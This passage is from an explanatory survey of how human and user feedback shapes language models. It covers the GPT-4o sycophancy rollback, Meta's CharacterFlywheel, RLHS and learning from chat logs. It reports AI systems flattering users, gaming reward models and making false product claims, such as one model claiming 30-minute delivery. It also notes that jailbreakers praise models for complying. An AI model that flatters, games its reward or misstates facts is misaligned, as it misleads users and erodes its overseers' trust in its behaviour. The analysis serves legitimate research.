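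It is less certain that endorsement harms people than that they prefer it. Reddit readers had judged the writer to be at fault in the imagined conflicts, but nobody heard the other side in the live conversations, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than endorsement making them more certain. The live experiment measured only what people intended to do after one conversation, not what they later did.

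A separate dispute concerns the paper's claim that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do. The biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected, in a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), that online comments and expert replies are a poor guide to how people behave face to face, where they flatter each other too. The researchers accept in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. They chose judgements by outsiders with no stake in the conflict because users often expect an AI model to be neutral. Friends may well flatter as much as chatbots do, but this would not change the results of the three experiments, which compared two kinds of AI-written reply with each other.

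### Rating advice after the outcome

In the successful experiments, raters could check most of what they were judging. A two-second clip shows whether a robot is upright, and a contractor with the source document can find an invented fact in a summary. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' evaluators couldn't finish reading the passage, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues' participants had only their own side of a quarrel. Lang and colleagues' theory of partly hidden behaviour predicts this pattern, but the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and questions. A stronger test would keep the task the same and change only what the rater knows.

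*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came close to such a test with a shopping assistant. A customer who needs, for instance, a television with 8K resolution must ask the assistant which of three models has it, because only the assistant can see the full list of features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, so a false claim about the resolution gets a good rating. In the paper's alternative, hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase and shows the rater whether the television met the requirement. The assistant's claims can raise the customer's hopes but don't affect the simulated outcome, so exaggerating no longer improves its rating.

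The researchers used DPO to train one version of Llama-3-8B on each kind of feedback and tested both versions on 200 people. These shoppers rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

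| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants looked equally good right after the conversation, but the one trained on immediate ratings left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Early satisfaction correlated with true utility for the other assistant, but did not correlate significantly for this one, so collecting more early ratings would not have exposed the problem.

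People evaluated these assistants but supplied none of the training choices. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and made those choices, so the experiment shows what changing the rater's information can do, but not that human raters would use the information equally well. The shop was also an easy case, with one clear requirement and an outcome that a simulator could read from a list. Even there, shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a high rating.

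Advice about a business or a quarrel has no such list, and its results may take months to appear. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but the check then depends on the simulator instead of the rater. If the simulator left out the cost of postage, it would show raters a profitable year for the dog-treat seller, and they would reward the flattering answer more confidently than they would have without the simulation.

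## Evidence from deployed systems

A company with a deployed assistant doesn't need to simulate the year after the assistant gives advice, because its users live through it. But users seldom report what happened. The dog-treat seller may click thumbs-up on the charming answer the evening they read it, and have forgotten the conversation by the time the first postage bill arrives. Paid annotators also judge answers before anyone knows the outcome, but they work through an assigned set of pairs under written guidelines. Users choose which answers to rate and when, and they leave most of them unrated.

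In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and stated or implied what was wrong with the last one. After the fifth turn, such corrections made up 83% of messages, probably because satisfied users had left by then.

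These rates depend on what counts as feedback. If repeated requests are included, about 45% of the follow-up messages in that sample were feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them.

The conversations in which users praise a model are also unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than random requests, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a set of logs from Chatbot Arena. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from people trying to get past a model's safeguards, who praised the model for complying so that it would go further. A reward model trained on that praise could teach a language model to drop its safeguards.

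A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it doesn't show whether a better answer was available or whether the user clicks thumbs-up on everything. In a comparison, the user, their mood and the request are the same for both answers, so their effects largely cancel out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Four days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. A reporter for Fortune (2025) who had asked ChatGPT for comments on outlines noticed that its replies grew more effusive, until it was calling the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

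The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and how recent its data were. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

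A change in weights can make a model flatter more often even if every separate reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward scores the critical answer about dog treats 0.1 points higher than the flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.41 points higher, the lead that a 60:40 split produces. The starting model flatters 20% of the time and β is 0.1. With the primary reward alone, the optimal policy flatters 8% of the time. This rises to 13%, still below the starting rate, if the thumbs reward gets a tenth of the total weight, and to 54% if it gets half.

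OpenAI's checks before the release mostly gave good results. The model did well on standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several of them were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

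The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting the model's flattery. OpenAI scores such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model scores better.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes.

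### What caused the sycophancy

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may each have contributed, with user feedback "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

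Neither statement gives the weight of the thumbs reward or the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. Neither reports a training run that left out only the thumbs reward, which would be the natural way to measure its effect. Restoring the old model didn't isolate the cause, because it undid all the changes at once.

The case is better evidence about testing than about the role of thumbs-up clicks. The developer withdrew the model within days even though it had pleased users in a short trial, so their approval was a poor guide to whether it was fit to release. The explanation based on thumbs-up clicks is plausible because it fits the amplification formula of Shapira and colleagues and the preference for endorsement that Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured in people seeking advice.

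In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, so that it would not rely on whether people liked an answer in the moment. To show that the new use of feedback worked, the company would have to publish sycophancy rates for models trained with the old and new methods.

This failure was also unusually easy to notice, and the failures that become public are probably the more blatant ones. The Fortune reporter enjoyed the compliments at first and only later wondered whether ChatGPT would ever point out a second-rate idea. People who are told that a weak plan is promising have little reason to complain, so a milder shift towards flattery might have stayed in the product much longer.

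### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has published much more detail about a product with a different aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed by April 2025. Meta's stated goal was to increase engagement, meaning how much people use the characters.

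Trained annotators chatted with the characters or read existing conversations and picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and used it as the main reward. Meta also trained smaller models on users' behaviour to predict, for example, whether someone would click thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Meta's case, unlike the GPT-4o case, has published results from control groups. For each new version, Meta randomly assigned some users to the new model and others to the current one for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures the amount of use among people who used them at all. Features that Meta added contributed to the gains alongside better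 feedback. Letting characters produce images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test.

Other measures improved too. In test chats, an AI judge found that the share of replies breaking a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of requests, the share fell less, from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15. On requests from real users, needless refusals fell from over 20% of replies to under 5%. But some abilities declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from.

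The annotators' comparisons went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 61% of new pairs from live chats collected at the same time, but on only 50–51% of pairs from the next three batches, no better than guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored the accuracy. In an A/B test, training on requests from conversations with the latest version also produced 10.6% more depth than training on requests from conversations with earlier versions.

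Meta also checked whether disagreement among annotators harms training. Three people judged each pair, and Meta trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs and another on a single randomly chosen vote for every pair. Tested on unanimous pairs, the two were almost equally accurate, at 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before this training. Tested against single votes, the model trained on unanimous pairs scored 59.0%, the same as before training. Scattered disagreement therefore did little harm to learning, as in the theory of random error, but it hid the improvement when the test used single votes.

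### Why Meta stopped optimising user signals

Version 12, the exception among the eight, was over-optimised. A reward model trained on user traffic rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on Meta's internal conversations, rated them higher in only 43.7%. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

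Meta now treats a win rate above 65% on its own reward models as a warning. It based this limit on a single failure, version 12. The next three versions stayed below the limit and engagement recovered, but Meta had also changed its data and annotator guidelines, partly because version 12 used too many emojis.

Nie and colleagues concluded that they shouldn't train the policy directly on predicted user signals after finding four biases in them. The signals had at first looked trustworthy. Predictions of thumbs-up clicks and of continued conversation agreed closely with the annotators' reward model, and both rose from version 7 to version 12, the version that failed.

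| Bias | What users do | What the reward learns to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore a clarifying question and click thumbs-up on the final answer | Long answers over clarifying questions |
| Praise at the end of a chat | Click thumbs-up when leaving, next to thanks and good wishes | Flattery |
| Unequal ratios between uses | Give more positive feedback in some uses than in others, such as romantic role play and image generation | The kind of conversation, whatever the quality of the reply |
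| Confounding context | React to how the whole conversation has gone | Replies that follow a pleasant exchange |

Delayed feedback would directly hurt the dog-treat seller. A good assistant might first ask how much a box weighs, and users are unlikely to give that question a thumbs-up.

The last two biases in the table come from rating answers one at a time. Annotators who compare two replies to the same message largely cancel these effects, because both replies share the same type of conversation and history. A model that predicts clicks can be quite accurate by recognising romantic role play, without learning what makes one reply better than another. A policy trained on its predictions could then raise its score by steering other conversations towards romance.

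Meta now uses the predictions only to help rank candidates. Its models write several replies to a message, and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score if it passes a threshold. Meta then trains the next version to imitate the kept replies. This limits how far a biased signal can move the model in one round, because the pipeline can only choose among replies that existing models already write. But it will still favour flattery if flattery raises the score, and Meta repeats the process with every version, so a small bias could build up.

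Meta's published measurements can't rule out an increase in sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement, but they report no measure of sycophancy. Engagement data can't substitute for such a measure, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an assistant that took their side.

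Some unwanted habits come from sources other than the raters. In one experiment, Meta removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't earn reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Learning from what users write

A complaint such as "you forgot postage" contains much more information than a thumbs-down. Few researchers can both train and test a model on live users, so most use stored conversations or simulated users. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used logs from an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated every user.

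| Work | Source of the feedback | How the researchers tested the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Live users and trained annotators | Randomised tests on live users |
| Liu and colleagues | Public conversation logs | AI judge on standard questions |
| Jin and colleagues | Public conversation logs; simulated users for mathematics | AI judge, ten people and standard tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | Logs from a deployed shopping assistant | Held-out logs and an AI judge |
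| Kongsilp | Simulated users | Simulated tasks with known outcomes |

Liu and colleagues searched chat logs for conversations in which users had criticised an answer. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write a better answer, either from the original request alone or from the request and the criticism. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the new answers. The results below are for conversations from WildChat, and higher scores are better.

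| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Reinforcing praised answers and discouraging criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew criticism | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

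Using the criticism gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it gave worse scores than copying the stronger model's answers to random requests and, for Vicuna, worse scores than no training.

One likely reason is that a follow-up message often adds a wish missing from the first. If a user asks for a plan and then says "make it shorter", a model may learn to write short plans for everyone. When a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS conversations, it preferred the one written with the criticism only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the follow-up.

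Jin and colleagues got better results with a similar idea. They kept the WildChat users' messages but had Llama-3.1-8B write new replies in place of ChatGPT's, so the users' complaints were originally about different answers. The same model then revised the criticised replies using the complaints, and DPO trained it to prefer its revisions. Its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as scored by an AI judge, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on revisions made without the complaints achieved 46.3%, so seeing the complaints accounted for about six of the 20 points. Ten people preferred the trained model to the starting one 73% of the time.

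Most of the gain depended on a filter that used a reward model to discard poor revisions and low-quality conversations. Without it, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Liu and colleagues describe no comparable filter, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Learning from users' complaints therefore still relied on ordinary reward modelling to select which complaints to use, and a bias in that reward model would affect what was learned from them.

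Jin and colleagues had no suitable logs for mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without correcting it. Training on revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always located the mistake correctly, because their remarks came from human checks of every step.

### Purchases and polite thanks

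In a shop, a purchase is a preference signal that costs the user money. Zhang and colleagues took 7,001 JD.com sessions that ended in a purchase and rewarded a model for ranking the purchased item highly. They then trained it further on customers' remarks in the conversations. On held-out sessions, the model ranked the purchased item first 42% of the time, up from 27%. According to an AI judge, it resolved the customer's complaint in 60% of cases, up from about 55%.

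The researchers note that purchases are rare and come long after most of the replies that led to them. In the first stage of training, the model learned only from sessions with a purchase, and so only from customers who had found something to buy. Customers also buy before the parcel arrives, so a purchase shows only that they expected to like the item.

One of the paper's examples shows the danger of judging by the conversation alone. A customer wanted clothes delivered the same day, and the original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model's answer included what appear to be two of the same sets and described its selection as supporting delivery within 30 minutes, and the AI judge marked the problem as solved.

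Kongsilp tested the effect of training a model on users' reactions every night for weeks. Small models with 0.6 billion parameters worked in a simulated shop during the day, then trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When acceptance depended on the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

A separate model that judged success from the customers' reactions was much less reliable. Simulated customers often thanked the assistant for trying before they gave up, and one version of the judge mistook this for success. Three of the five models that learned from it collapsed after the first night and almost stopped completing purchases. The next version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five models then scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of the attempts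 they learned from had succeeded. Kongsilp doesn't know why. These models had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for those that learned from the true outcome.

In a second setting, simulated customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see the database where the changes were supposed to happen. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of the larger, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on this feedback fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, so misleading thanks may explain only part of the fall. With three runs each, the difference between the two methods could also be chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on thanks at 2%. This is consistent with Lang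 and colleagues' theory, in which interpreting feedback more accurately can't recover information the rater didn't have.

### Human comparisons in 2026

The companies' own documents only partly show how much they still rely on human comparisons. For Meta's social chatbot, comparisons by trained annotators supplied the main reward throughout, while AI judges and simple programs monitored matters such as preachy tone, length and failures to follow instructions. Meta had no automatic check for whether a reply was engaging, so it kept paying people to compare replies. In the JD.com experiments, purchases and an AI model that interpreted customers' remarks replaced annotators entirely.

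OpenAI has disclosed less about its general-purpose models. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, explains that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but doesn't give the proportions of the reward that came from people, AI judges and automatic checks. Elsewhere the card credits the model's better behaviour partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, again without a breakdown.

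OpenAI may still use human comparisons. In 2025 it listed users' approval among several rewards, and if leading labs treat human judgements as a competitive advantage, as Lambert reports, they have a reason to keep the details private. The card includes many tests of the finished model, such as how safely it answers difficult requests. These can reveal a fault, but outsiders can't trace it to the feedback that caused it without knowing the rewards and their weights.
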